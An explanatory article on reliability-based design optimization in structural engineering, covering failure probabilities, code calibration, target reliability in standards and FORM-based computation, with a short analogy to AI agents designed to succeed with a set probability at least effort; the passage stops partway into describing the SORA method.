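# Reliability-based design optimization in structural engineering as a precedent for AI agents that must succeed with a set probability

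## Designing a structure to a target failure probability

Reliability-based design optimization (RBDO) is a structural engineering method for finding the lightest or cheapest design whose calculated probability of failure stays below a chosen limit. Engineers have worked on it since about 1960. In ordinary practice, a building code sets how much stronger than the expected load each beam or column must be. With RBDO, the engineer chooses an acceptable risk and calculates the margin from it. Some proposals for limited AI agents have the same form, in that the agent must reach its goal with at least a set probability while using as little effort as possible.

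### Load, resistance and failure

A structural member fails when the load, the force it has to carry, exceeds its resistance, the force it can carry. Galambos, in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings*, a 1972 introduction for engineers new to the subject, treats both as random variables. Wind, snow and crowds vary, as does steel from one batch to the next, and imperfect construction and simplified theory add uncertainty. Resistance is typically well above load, but the tails of the two distributions overlap, so a heavy load can exceed the resistance of a weak member.

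Engineers call the boundary between acceptable and failed behaviour a limit state. They write it as a function g that is zero or negative when the structure fails, and the simplest version is resistance minus load. NIST, the US standards agency (then the National Bureau of Standards), separated two kinds of limit state in its proposal for the 1980 American building-load standard. Ultimate limit states include overturning, buckling, fatigue and the spread of local damage into general collapse. Failure also includes serviceability limit states, such as cracks, sagging floors and vibration that bothers the occupants. For a water tank, engineers may check for leakage before they check strength. A real structure therefore has many limit states, and somebody has to list them before any calculation can start.

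The failure probability is the probability that g is zero or less. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) describes how to calculate it by integrating the joint probability distribution of all the uncertain loads, strengths and dimensions over every combination that makes the structure fail. A failure probability means very little without a stated period, because a roof that has to last fifty winters will probably meet a heavier snowfall than a roof that has to last one.

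These probabilities are small and awkward to compare, so engineers usually convert them to a reliability index, β = −Φ⁻¹(failure probability). Here Φ(x), the standard normal distribution function, is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. A higher β means a lower failure probability.

| Reliability index β | Failure probability Φ(−β) | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
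| 3.0 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 740 |
| 3.8 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 14,000 |
| 4.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 770,000 |

Small increases in β correspond to large reductions in failure probability. Going from 3.0 to 3.8 divides the probability by about 19, and going from 3.8 to 4.7 divides it by about 56. For β between 1 and 4, Vrouwenvelder suggests 10 to the power −β as a rough estimate of the failure probability, though at 3.8 this is already too high by a factor of about two.

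Engineers still argue about how to interpret a structure's failure probability, according to Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*. Many call the figures "nominal" because each one is conditional on a model and on the observations the engineer had. A building with a β of 3.8 has a failure probability of 7 in 100,000 under the engineer's models of load and strength. Whether 7 in 100,000 such buildings actually fall down is a separate, empirical question.

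### The optimization problem

Let d stand for the design, meaning whatever the engineer is free to choose: thicknesses, areas, the layout of the bars. Let c(d) be its cost or weight, let X collect everything random, and give each limit state its own function g₁, g₂ and so on. Leaving aside simple bounds (no negative thicknesses), the problem that Moustapha and Sudret (2019), in *Surrogate-assisted reliability-based design optimization*, present as the prevalent one in current research is:

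minimize c(d)

subject to P[gₖ(d, X) ≤ 0] ≤ pₖ for every limit state k

This formulation selects the cheapest design whose probability of violating each listed limit state stays under its cap. The constraint can equally well be written with the reliability index, as βₖ(d) ≥ β_T, where β_T is the target reliability, the lowest index allowed. Sørensen and Thoft-Christensen's *Structural Optimization with Reliability Constraints* used this form in the 1980s, with one index for the whole structure. Mathematicians call the general form chance-constrained programming, from the work of Charnes and Cooper, and *Chance-Constrained Optimization Model for Structural Design* (1991) also uses that name for the engineering version.

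Early formulations minimized the sum of the construction cost and the expected cost of failure. This is arguably more principled, but Moustapha and Sudret report that it was of little practical use because structural failure was too difficult to price properly. It is now used mainly in research on life-cycle costs. Another version fixes the budget and maximizes reliability. Capping the failure probability avoids having to price a collapse explicitly, but someone still has to choose the cap.

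Extra material usually costs money and reduces the failure probability, so an optimization routine removes material until a constraint prevents it from removing more. Engineers call a constraint active when the final design meets it exactly. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) gives an example in which the optimizer decides which parts of a region should contain material. After some early fluctuation, the failure probability settled near its allowed limit, and a check with 200,000 simulated cases estimated it at 0.0012. A design with a similar amount of material but no reliability constraint had a failure probability of 0.0158, about 13 times as high. Most of the improvement must have come from where the material was placed, since the optimizer had put extra bars inside the structure to deal with the critical stresses.

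The same pressure can remove almost all the material from parts of a design, because the problem includes no reward for material beyond what the listed constraints require. Sørensen and Thoft-Christensen optimized a model of a steel offshore platform with 48 members in seven size groups, and in their better solution three of the groups shrank to almost nothing.

### A bar in tension

*Structural Safety Criteria* (Köhler, 2025), a set of course slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a minimal example with one decision and one limit state. A load pulls on a bar, and the engineer chooses the bar's cross-sectional area a, in square millimetres. The bar's strength per unit area, C, has a mean of 1 kilonewton per square millimetre and a standard deviation of 0.10. The load, S, has a mean of 1 kilonewton and a standard deviation of 0.34. C and S are independent and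 normally distributed. Less area means less material, so the problem is to find the smallest a that meets the target failure probability.

The limit state function is

g = aC − S

and its mean is a − 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of g is (0.10a)² + 0.34², or 0.01a² + 0.1156. The difference of two independent normal variables is itself normal, which means that the failure probability depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean of g from zero. That number is the reliability index:

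β = (a − 1)/√(0.01a² + 0.1156)

With a = 1 the average strength equals the average load, β is zero, and the bar fails half the time. For a target of 3.0, set β to 3 and square both sides:

(a − 1)² = 9(0.01a² + 0.1156)

This rearranges to 0.91a² − 2a − 0.0404 = 0, and the positive root is a ≈ 2.22. For a target of 3.8 the same steps give 0.8556a² − 2a − 0.6693 = 0, with a ≈ 2.63. (Köhler prints 2.615 for this case, which gives a β of about 3.77. The equation solves at 2.634.)

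The second bar has 19% more material than the first, and its failure probability is 7 in 100,000, compared with 1.3 in 1,000 for the first. A further 21% of material, up to an area of 3.19, raises β to 4.7 and lowers the failure probability to about 1.3 in a million. Large gains in safety seem to need little extra material here, largely because the calculation assumes that loads and strengths follow a normal distribution, whose tails thin out extremely fast.

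The target constraint is active at the solution, an area of 2.634. A smaller area gives a β below 3.8, and a larger one uses more material than the target requires. As the area grows, β approaches 10 but never reaches it, because the scatter in the bar's strength grows in proportion to the strength itself.

### The alternative: fixed safety factors

Most design offices do none of this. A safety factor is a fixed number by which required strength is raised, or assumed strength lowered, and a partial factor applies to one load or one material. In Köhler's version for the same bar, the engineer looks up a standard value for the strength, cₖ, and one for the load, sₖ, together with two partial factors, γ_C and γ_S, and then checks that

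a·cₖ/γ_C ≥ γ_S·sₖ

This rule takes one line of arithmetic and uses no probabilities. A computer can also minimize weight under it. *Reliability-based design optimization using kriging surrogates and subset simulation* (2011) describes RBDO as taking the constraints of the deterministic problem and limiting the probability of violating each one.

The drawback of a fixed safety factor is that the failure probability still depends on how much the loads and strengths vary. The bar with an area of 2.63 has a mean strength 2.63 times the mean load. If only the load's standard deviation changes, from 0.34 to 0.20, β rises to 4.9 and the failure probability falls to about 4 in 10 million. If the standard deviation is 0.50, β drops to 2.9 and the failure probability rises to about 2 in 1,000, roughly five thousand times higher than at 0.20 with the same safety factor.

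NIST illustrates the point with two concrete roofs designed for the same snow load and the same allowable stress, one a heavy beam-and-slab roof and the other a thin folded plate. The heavy roof is less likely to fail because most of its load is its own weight, which engineers can estimate far more precisely than snow. The problem is worse when loads counteract each other. In another NIST example, dead weight compresses the base of a tower while wind pulls on one side of it. The designer keeps the net tension at half the tensile strength, an apparent safety factor of two. But the net tension is a small difference between two large numbers, so a wind load only 20% higher than assumed uses up the entire margin. Engineers have blamed this mechanism for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England. Partial factors help because a code can assign a larger factor to the more variable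 load.

Designs optimized under safety factors can be too heavy or too weak. Moustapha and Sudret say that partial factors often produce unnecessarily conservative and costly designs, while Lopez and Beck, in *Reliability-based design optimization strategies based on FORM*, warn that optimizing under them can lower reliability. According to *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021), overly conservative designs are the typical result, but badly chosen factors can give unreliable ones. Both can happen because a factor carries no information about the distribution of g, so a designer who has only the factor cannot tell whether a particular design is too heavy or too weak.

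RBDO's need for that distribution is a weakness of its own. Galambos called the two approaches "idealized extremes." The traditional factor implies that nothing about the structure can be quantified statistically, while the probability of survival implies that everything can. Yield stress and wind can be measured, but in 1972 most construction imperfections could not be, and Galambos doubted that some of the necessary information would ever be complete.

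### Where the method came from

The probabilistic approach drew heavily on aircraft design. Shortly after the Second World War, the American Society of Civil Engineers and Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers each set up a committee on structural safety, and Galambos notes that each included at least one person with a background in aircraft design. Wartime work in that industry had shown that engineers could treat some loads and material properties statistically. The best-known result was a paper by Alfred Freudenthal, the subject of Columbia University's *Father of Structural Reliability*. Freudenthal (1956) showed how to calculate safety factors from the expected variation in loads and strengths, taking economics into account.

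Freudenthal's final result was still a safety factor. For the next step, minimizing cost while limiting the probability of failure, Moustapha and Sudret cite a 1960 paper by Hilton and Feigen on minimum-weight design. Kalaba, working at the RAND Corporation, improved Hilton and Feigen's computing procedure and added the cost of materials in *Design of minimal weight structures for given reliability and cost* (1961).

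In an early NASA study, *Structural Optimization with Probability of Failure Constraint*, Ghista (1966) sized a two-bar truss three times. The first design guarded against extreme values, with the load six standard deviations above its mean and the strength six below, and had a weight parameter of 4.28. Allowing a failure probability of 1 in 100 reduced this to 3.23, a saving of about a quarter. Allowing 1 in 5 reduced it only another 6%, to 3.05, while making failure twenty times as likely. Ghista thought accepting more risk to save weight was sensible for some products. If a mission uses fifty missiles, one or two duds do not matter much, whereas a Mars lander gets a single attempt and might need a failure probability of 1 in 10 million.

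Fred Moses and David Kinser, at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland, worked on the problem next. Frangopol's review, *Structural Optimization Using Reliability Concepts* (1985), lists Kinser's 1966 thesis and the pair's June 1967 paper, "Optimum Structural Design with Failure Probability Constraints". In a second paper that year, Moses and Kinser (1967) worked out when a designer may treat different ways of failing as statistically independent. Independence is often unsafe to assume, because the same storm loads every member at once. Moses (1970) applied the method to trusses and to rigid frames with redundant members.

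### The same problem for an AI agent

A success-constrained agent picks the plan of least effort or cost among those it estimates will succeed with at least a set probability. If told to deliver a parcel with probability 0.99, it estimates each plan's chance of success, discards every plan below 0.99, and picks the remaining plan that needs the least effort. The plan corresponds to the design d, effort to weight, and a parcel that never arrives to the failure event, with the failure probability capped at 0.01. Proponents hope that such an agent would stop at good enough rather than keep gathering resources for a little more certainty.

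Research on automated planning has studied similar agents. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) represents failures as dead ends, states from which the goal cannot be reached. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a criterion called minimum cost given maximum probability, under which a planner first maximizes the probability of reaching the goal, then minimizes the cost of achieving that probability. Applied to the bar, this rule would never settle on an area, because adding steel always moves β slightly closer to 10. A success-constrained designer with a target β of 3.8 stops at an area of 2.63.

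The two problems have the same form, and engineers have decades of experience with theirs. According to Vrouwenvelder, though, they do full probabilistic calculations of realistic structures mostly in research, and in daily practice rely on partial factors that code committees have tuned, to some extent, to reliability targets. Even so, engineers have had to choose a target failure probability, search for a design that only just meets it, and work out what their models missed. Anyone building an agent that must succeed with a set probability has to do the same.

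## Choosing the target failure probability

Engineers have chosen the maximum allowed failure probability in three ways. One is to calculate the reliability of existing buildings that people accept and require new ones to match it. Another is to minimize the sum of the construction cost and the expected cost of failure. The third is to cap the risk to life, requiring extra safety as long as it saves lives at a price society can afford. Committees that write building codes usually make this choice for everyone else, which NIST called a grave responsibility when it looked back on its 1980 load study.

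### Matching accepted practice

The usual route is code calibration, which means choosing the safety factors in a code so that designs made with them come close to a target reliability. It goes like this:

1. Choose the range of structures the code will cover, and give each type i a weight wᵢ for how common it is.
2. Design each one under the old code and calculate its reliability index βᵢ.
3. Pick a target β_T, often near the average of those values.
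4. Adjust the partial factors to minimize Σ wᵢ(βᵢ − β_T)², recalculating each βᵢ for the new designs.

The square in the last step penalizes designs above and below the target equally, and large deviations much more than small ones.

Ellingwood, Galambos, MacGregor and Cornell did this for the United States in the 1980 study, which NIST published. They calculated β over a 50-year period for typical members that satisfied the codes of 1979:

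| Member and governing load | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brick wall, inspected work, occupancy load | 7.4 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Same wall, uninspected work | 4.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Concrete beam, snow | 3.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Steel beam, snow | 2.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Concrete beam, occupancy load | 2.8 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Steel beam, occupancy load | 2.5 | 6.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Members carrying mostly wind | about 2 | 2 × 10⁻² |
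| Steel beam, earthquake, Boston | 2.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻² |
| Steel beam, earthquake, Los Angeles | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻² |

Taken literally, the calculated values meant that the Los Angeles beam had a 7% chance of reaching its limit state within 50 years, and the inspected brick wall had a chance of 7 in 100 trillion. No amount of testing could confirm the figure for the wall. The four engineers suspected that the low reliability values for wind and earthquakes, such as the beam's, were partly an artefact of analysing members one at a time. In a real building, the cladding and neighbouring members take some of the load. Buildings also did not seem to be having problems.

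So they kept the differences. Their target reliability indices were 3.0 for dead weight combined with occupancy or snow, 2.5 when wind was included, and 1.75 when earthquakes were. This meant accepting a calculated failure probability 30 times higher in earthquakes than under snow. They said that the profession should either justify this gap or close it, but that their report was not the place to do so.

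The 1980 team relied on judgement as well as the formula to choose the factors. They minimized squared differences in required strength instead of squared differences in β, and their weights were best estimates with little data behind them. The best factor for dead weight came out at about 1.10, but the team doubted that engineers would accept anything so low and fixed it at 1.2. To keep the rules simple, they used a single factor of 1.6 for occupancy and snow loads. An unconstrained fit for steel beams had given 2.10 for occupancy load, so they compensated by reducing the strength that designers could assume. Even with these compromises, β for typical steel beams became more uniform, ranging from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new rules compared with 2.1 to 3.1 under the old ones.

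This approach is attractive because nobody has to put a price on a collapse or a death, and because it uses much experience that engineers never recorded as statistics. The 1980 authors wanted the new rules to produce essentially the same designs overall, because they thought codes should change cautiously. The weakness is that if the old practice was wasteful or too risky on average, the new code will be too.

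### Calibrating one factor by hand

Three versions of the bar in tension each carry a mean load of 1 kilonewton and have a mean strength of 1 kilonewton per square millimetre, with a standard deviation of 10%. Variable load makes up 25%, 50% or 75% of the mean load, depending on the version, and dead weight makes up the rest. The standard deviation is 40% of the mean for the variable load and 10% for the dead weight. All the quantities are independent and normally distributed.

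The old code requires a mean strength of twice the mean load, which gives every bar an area of 2. For the bar with half its load variable, the variance of g is

(0.10 × 2)² + (0.10 × 0.5)² + (0.40 × 0.5)² = 0.0825

and β = (2 − 1)/√0.0825 = 3.48. The other two bars have β values of 4.24 and 2.77. The average is 3.5, so take that as the target and weight the three bars equally.

The new code will have a factor of 1.5 on dead weight and an unknown factor γ on variable load. If v is the variable share, the required area is 1.5(1 − v) + γv. Trying different values of γ gives:

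| Rule | β, 25% variable | β, 50% variable | β, 75% variable | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 4.24 | 3.48 | 2.77 | 1.09 |
| γ = 2.50 | 3.49 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 0.031 |
| γ = 2.56 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.42 | 0.011 |
| γ = 2.60 | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.48 | 0.018 |

The best value is about 2.56. The three areas become 1.77, 2.03 and 2.30, which takes only 1.5% more material in total. The average β barely changes, but the average failure probability falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,300. Nearly all of the old risk came from the bar with the most variable load, and the new rule moves material to it from the bar with the least variable load.

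Real codes have room for the same kind of improvement. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, examined the European building standards using 810 design cases covering nine combinations of material and failure mode. Bending in concrete got 40% of the weight because it is so common. With the existing factors and the simplest of three permitted rules for combining loads, the weighted average β was 3.74 over 50 years, close to the official target of 3.8. But individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, and a design with a β of 2.4 is about 2,400 times as likely to fail as one with a β of 4.5.

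The existing rules apply a factor of 1.5 to every variable load. When Köhler and colleagues let the factor differ by load type, calibration gave 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for occupancy, while the factor on permanent load fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of β dropped from 0.46 to 0.24. Most of the remaining scatter was between materials, whose factors they had not changed. The other two rules for combining loads gave average β values of about 3.5, and each country picks which of the three to use. In roughly 20 years of use, no one had reported more failures under the weaker rules.

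### Minimizing the total cost

An economic calculation can, at least in principle, show whether old practice was any good, which calibration to that practice cannot do. Köhler (2020) sets out such a calculation in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, using a model by Rüdiger Rackwitz in which society replaces a structure whenever it fails or becomes obsolete.

For the bar, let a be the area, C_I the cost of each extra square millimetre, and C₀ the construction cost that does not depend on a. A failure means rebuilding, plus further losses H such as damaged property, lost production and compensation for injuries. Let P(a) be the annual failure probability, r the interest rate, ω the annual rate at which structures become obsolete, and D the cost of demolition. The expected total cost in today's money is

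C₀ + C_I·a + (C₀ + C_I·a + H)·P(a)/r + (C₀ + C_I·a + D)·ω/r

Setting the derivative to zero and dropping the small terms leaves

−P′(a) ≈ C_I(r + ω)/(C₀ + H)

The left side is the reduction in annual failure probability from one more square millimetre of steel. The right side is the yearly cost of that steel divided by the cost of a failure. Adding steel saves more than it costs only until the area reaches the optimum.

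Suppose each extra square millimetre costs 1 unit of money and a failure costs 1,000. The interest rate is 3%, and structures last 50 years on average, so ω is 0.02. The right side is then 5 in 100,000. The load on the original bar had a standard deviation of 0.34, and we now take that load to be the highest in one year. The best area is then 2.96, and the optimal β is 4.35. If a failure costs 10,000, the best area is 3.28 and the optimal β is 4.8. A tenfold increase in the cost of failure reduces the optimal failure probability almost tenfold but adds only 11% to the steel. A rough estimate of the cost of failure may therefore be good enough, although this again depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution.

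The optimum depends on P only through its slope. Köhler points out that the risk of gross human error therefore drops out of the calculation, provided that extra strength does not change it. The resulting target can be right for choosing the area even if actual structures fail much more often than it implies.

The hard part is H. One approach that Köhler describes is to assume that existing codes are optimal on average and work out what H they imply. This is practical, but it brings accepted practice back in through the side door. Deaths are particularly awkward to price. According to *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* (2021), different ways of pricing them lead to inconsistent targets, and it is better to treat cost and human safety separately. (A price on failure and a cap on its probability can select the same design, so choosing a cap does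 not entirely avoid the issue.)

### Capping the risk to life

An owner could find it cheapest to build something that kills people too often. The third approach therefore sets a floor under the economic optimum. It uses an amount that a society is willing, or able, to pay to prevent one additional death. Call this amount W, and let N be the number of deaths expected if the structure fails. The design is acceptable once

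−P′(a) ≤ C_I(r + ω)/(W·N)

This is the cost equation with W·N in place of the cost of failure. The engineer must keep adding material until the next square millimetre would cost more than W per life saved. A private owner may use a high interest rate to find the cheapest design, but Köhler requires society's rate, roughly 2 to 5%, for this check.

W can come from the life quality index, which Nathwani, Pandey and Lind presented in 1997. The index is g^q × e, where g is income per person, e is life expectancy, and the exponent q reflects how people divide their time between work and leisure. Safety spending lowers g and raises e. W is the spending per life saved at which these two effects cancel out.

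Köhler gives values from the international standard ISO 2394, based on 2008 incomes and adjusted for purchasing power. At 3% interest, W is about $2.8 million in the United States, $3.5 million in Norway and $48,000 in Mali. These are amounts for small reductions in risk across a population, and Köhler warns against reading them as the value of a particular person's life. The method still requires far less safety in a poor country than in a rich one. If a square millimetre of steel costs the same in both, the limit on the slope is about 60 times looser in Mali than in the United States. One could defend this difference on the grounds that Mali has better ways to save lives with its money, but accepting it is an ethical judgement, even though the difference comes from a formula.

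### Targets in current standards

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group that publishes a model code for probabilistic design, based its targets on cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures. *Target Reliability* sorts structures by the ratio of total cost (construction plus failure) to construction cost. The consequences of failure are minor if the ratio is below about 2, as for farm buildings and masts. They are moderate between 2 and 5, as for offices and apartments, and large between 5 and 10, as for hospitals, theatres and major bridges. Above 10, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

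The JCSS targets also depend on how much safety costs. For a one-year period, they range from 3.1, where consequences are minor and safety is expensive, to 4.7, where consequences are large and safety is cheap. The target for the most common case is 4.2. JCSS advises a lower target when loads or strengths are very uncertain, as with earthquakes, because reaching a high one would be prohibitively expensive. Targets for existing structures are usually lower too, since strengthening a finished building costs more than adding steel during design.

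*Target Reliability II* (Köhler, 2025) shows the same table for ISO 2394. In 2026, ISO reviewed and confirmed the current edition of that standard, *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015).

EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, has three consequence classes and does not account for the cost of safety. Its 2002 edition gives targets for both one year and 50 years. A second generation is now replacing it, and Köhler and colleagues give the same 50-year target of 3.8 for that version. The new standard's British edition, BSI's *Eurocode*, incorporates a 2026 amendment and gives 30 March 2028 as the date when Britain withdraws the first generation. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, describe a continuing discussion about both target levels and partial factors.

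ASCE 7-22 is the successor to the US standard that the 1980 study was written for. Its target reliability indices depend on the importance of the building and on whether failure would be sudden or widespread. For loads other than earthquakes and similar extreme events, they range from 2.5 to 4.5 over 50 years.

| Standard | Period | Minor consequences | Ordinary buildings | Serious consequences |
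|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCSS and ISO 2394, normal cost of safety | 1 year | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| EN 1990 (2002) | 1 year | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| EN 1990 (2002) | 50 years | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| ASCE 7-22, gradual and local failure | 50 years | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.25–3.5 |

The classes do not match exactly between standards, but for an ordinary building over one year, EN 1990 sets a target reliability index of 4.7 and JCSS sets 4.2, a tenfold difference in failure probability. Köhler found no documentation of how the European committee arrived at 4.7, and considers it high compared with what Eurocode designs achieve, with older codes and with the results of cost optimization. EN 1990 is also inconsistent, because one annex calls its figures minimum values that every design should reach and another uses them as targets for the average.

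The standard also separates the classes fairly weakly. It multiplies unfavourable loads by 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, depending on the class. In Köhler's test, this changed β by less than the official targets imply. Within a single class, changing the ratio of permanent to variable load changed β by about as much as the difference between the lowest and highest class targets.

### One year and fifty years

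The European targets of 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years look like different requirements. They can be the same one. If p₁ is the failure probability in one year, the probability of at least one failure in 50 years is

p₅₀ = 1 − (1 − p₁)⁵⁰

A one-year β of 4.7 means a yearly failure probability, p₁, of 1.3 in a million. Over 50 years this adds up to about 65 in a million, which is a β of 3.8.

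The formula assumes that failures in different years are independent and that the structure does not deteriorate. This is reasonable if the main danger is an unusually severe storm, because the worst storm in one year has little bearing on the worst storm in the next. It works badly if the main danger is that the builder used weak concrete, because the concrete is just as weak every year. In the extreme case, a structure that survives its first year will survive all 50, so the one-year and 50-year failure probabilities are equal. A 50-year β of 3.8 then permits a one-year β of 3.8, far below the 4.7 given by the formula. Real structures fall between these extremes. Köhler finds that the independence formula is accurate enough if the correlation between failures in different years is below about 0.5, which tends to hold for light structures under highly variable loads. The correlation can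 be well above 0.5 for heavy structures with steady loads.

The choice of period also matters for structures with a different design life. For a temporary building that will stand for ten years, the annual target of 4.7 allows a failure probability of 1.3 in a million each year, while the lifetime target of 3.8 allows about 7 in a million each year. According to Köhler, EN 1990 does not specify which to use. An annual limit makes more sense for protecting people, because a building's short life does not reduce their risk in any given year. The lifetime target fits the economic argument better, since a short-lived building has less time to repay spending on safety.

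### A target belongs to its probability model

Go back to the bar with half its load variable, and suppose that a second engineer puts the standard deviation of the variable load at 50% of its mean instead of 40%. The old code's three designs have not changed, but on the second engineer's model their average β is 3.16, where the first engineer got 3.50. Each engineer now calibrates to accepted practice and uses the resulting target to size the bar. This table gives the required area for each combination of model and target:

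| Model of the variable load | Target 3.50 | Target 3.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 40% | 2.01 | 1.88 |
| Standard deviation 50% | 2.17 | 2.03 |

An engineer who uses each model with its own target gets areas of 2.01 and 2.03, which are practically the same bar, even though the failure probabilities differ by a factor of more than three. Using the first model with the second target makes the bar 6% lighter, and using the second model with the first target makes it 7% heavier. An engineer who adopts a better load model but keeps the old target therefore changes the safety of the design, possibly without noticing.

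JCSS's *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* describes a purely formal reading of structural reliability in which the absolute probabilities have no meaning. Under this reading, a code with larger standard deviations and correspondingly higher permitted failure probabilities is fully equivalent to the original. JCSS finds this reading hard to maintain, because engineers also want to update their models with new data and weigh risks against costs, which requires meaningful probabilities. It prefers to treat the probabilities as degrees of belief, which should be right on average over many decisions if the judgements behind them are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. The calculated probabilities also leave out gross errors, which JCSS names as one of the main reasons why they differ from observed failure rates.

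Köhler calls it a misconception to treat reliability as a property of the structure rather than of the analysis. Some design equations are more conservative than others, so a single absolute target can produce different levels of real safety even within one code. Calibrating to the old code's average avoids part of this problem, because a bias that affects the old and new designs equally cancels out, but the comparison doesn't show how safe either set of designs is. Köhler suggests instead choosing the partial factors that minimize total expected cost across all the structures the code covers, without setting a target β.

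The meaning of the 0.99 in the parcel example also depends on the agent's model. Two agents given that target can choose very different plans if one has a more optimistic model of what can go wrong. Before choosing a target, engineers could at least run their models on thousands of buildings that people already accepted.

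## Finding the cheapest design that meets the target

Sizing the bar in tension took one quadratic equation because the bar had one dimension to choose and two random variables, both normal. A real structure usually needs a finite-element model, which divides it into thousands of small pieces and calculates the forces in each. One run of the model gives the value of g for one design under one set of loads and strengths. The engineer needs many runs to estimate how often a design fails, and has to repeat this for other designs to find a cheaper one.

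### Simulation and its sample-size problem

According to Lopez and Beck, calculating the failure probability by ordinary numerical integration is practical only up to five or six random variables. The obvious alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which researchers draw random loads and strengths, run the model, and count the failures. This works for any limit state, however complicated, and researchers use it to check other methods.

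Rare failures take a very large number of runs to count. If the true failure probability is P, the estimate from N runs has a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/N). When P is small, getting this down to 10% of P takes about 100/P runs. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke, 2026) gives the example of a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, which takes about a billion runs to estimate. For a β of 3.8, it takes about 1.4 million. Lopez and Beck tested a steel plate whose finite-element model took about 15 seconds per run. At that speed, 1.4 million runs would take almost eight months and produce a single estimate.

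### The most probable failure point

The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces most of those runs with a search for one point. It has three steps:

1. Convert the random variables into independent standard normal variables, u₁, u₂ and so on. A normal variable becomes its mean plus u times its standard deviation. For other distributions, match percentiles, so that the median load corresponds to u = 0.
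2. Find the point on the failure boundary, g = 0, that is closest to the origin.
3. Replace the boundary with a flat surface touching it at that point. If the distance from the origin is β, the estimated failure probability is Φ(−β).

The probability density of standard normal variables depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. The point on the boundary closest to the origin is therefore the most likely combination of values that makes the structure fail. Engineers call it the most probable failure point.

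For the bar in tension, the strength is C = 1 + 0.10u₁ and the load is S = 1 + 0.34u₂, which gives

g = (a − 1) + 0.10a·u₁ − 0.34u₂

When the area is 2.634, the closest point to the origin on the line g = 0 is u₁ = −2.33, u₂ = 3.00, at a distance of 3.80. This corresponds to a strength 23% below average and a load about twice the average. The search gives both the reliability index and the most likely failure conditions, so the engineer can see whether to worry more about the load or the steel.

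FORM is exact here because the boundary is a straight line. It can also be exact when the variables are not normal. *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (Moustapha and Sudret, 2026) sizes a column of width b and height h that buckles when its load exceeds kπ²Ebh³/(12L²). The stiffness E, the length L and the correction factor k are lognormal, meaning their logarithms are normal. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, so the boundary is again straight. If the permitted failure probability is 5%, the cheapest column is a square with sides of 238 mm. The same calculation for a β of 3.8 gives sides of 253 mm, which uses 13% more material and makes the failure probability about 690 times lower.

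Curved boundaries cause errors in FORM. If every point outside a circle of radius 3 around the origin is a failure, FORM replaces the circle with a straight line and gives a failure probability of 1 in 740. The true value is exp(−3²/2), or 1 in 90. For a ten-dimensional sphere of the same radius, FORM still gives 1 in 740, but the true value is 53%. Real boundaries rarely surround the origin like this, but the example shows that a correct β does not guarantee a correct probability.

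FORM also leaves out failure regions that are nearly as close as the closest one. Buckingham and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem when the aim is to maximize reliability, because the best design is then as far as possible from every boundary and sits between several equally probable failure points. The conversion in the first step can also introduce errors, because engineers seldom know the full joint distribution. According to Lopez and Beck, engineers have at best a separate distribution for each variable and perhaps some correlations.

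In importance sampling, the engineer draws simulation samples from a distribution that makes failure more common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. One way to do this is to centre the samples on the most probable failure point instead of the average case. For the bar with a β of 3.8, half of the samples are then failures, and about 430 samples give the accuracy that otherwise takes 1.4 million. Subset simulation instead splits a rare failure into a chain of more common events. A probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and a few hundred runs per step are enough for a rough estimate.

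### The double loop

The most direct way to optimize a design is to put the reliability calculation inside the search for a cheaper design:

1. Start with a trial design.
2. For each limit state, search for the most probable failure point and calculate how β would change with each dimension of the design.
3. Use this information to choose a better design.
4. Repeat until the design stops changing.

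The costs multiply. If the search visits 50 designs, each with ten limit states that take 20 model runs apiece, it needs 10,000 runs.

There are two ways to do the calculation in step 2. With the reliability index approach, the engineer finds the distance to the failure boundary and compares it with the target:

minimize ‖u‖ subject to g(d, u) = 0, then require ‖u‖ ≥ β_T

With the performance measure approach, the engineer fixes the distance at the target and looks for the worst point there:

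minimize g(d, u) subject to ‖u‖ = β_T, then require g(d, u) ≥ 0

A design that passes one test normally passes the other, but the second search is usually easier. It stays on a sphere of known radius, so only the direction is unknown. The first search has to reach a boundary that may be far away, or may not exist at all if the design cannot fail under the model. Lopez and Beck cite tests in which the reliability index approach never settled on an answer when the variables had uniform or Gumbel distributions. (Engineers often use Gumbel distributions for extreme loads.)

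### Taking the two loops apart

Du and Chen (2004), in *Sequential Optimization and Reliability Assessment Method for Efficient Probabilistic Design*, avoid running a reliability analysis for every trial design. Their method, known as SORA, alternates between ordinary optimization and reliability analysis:

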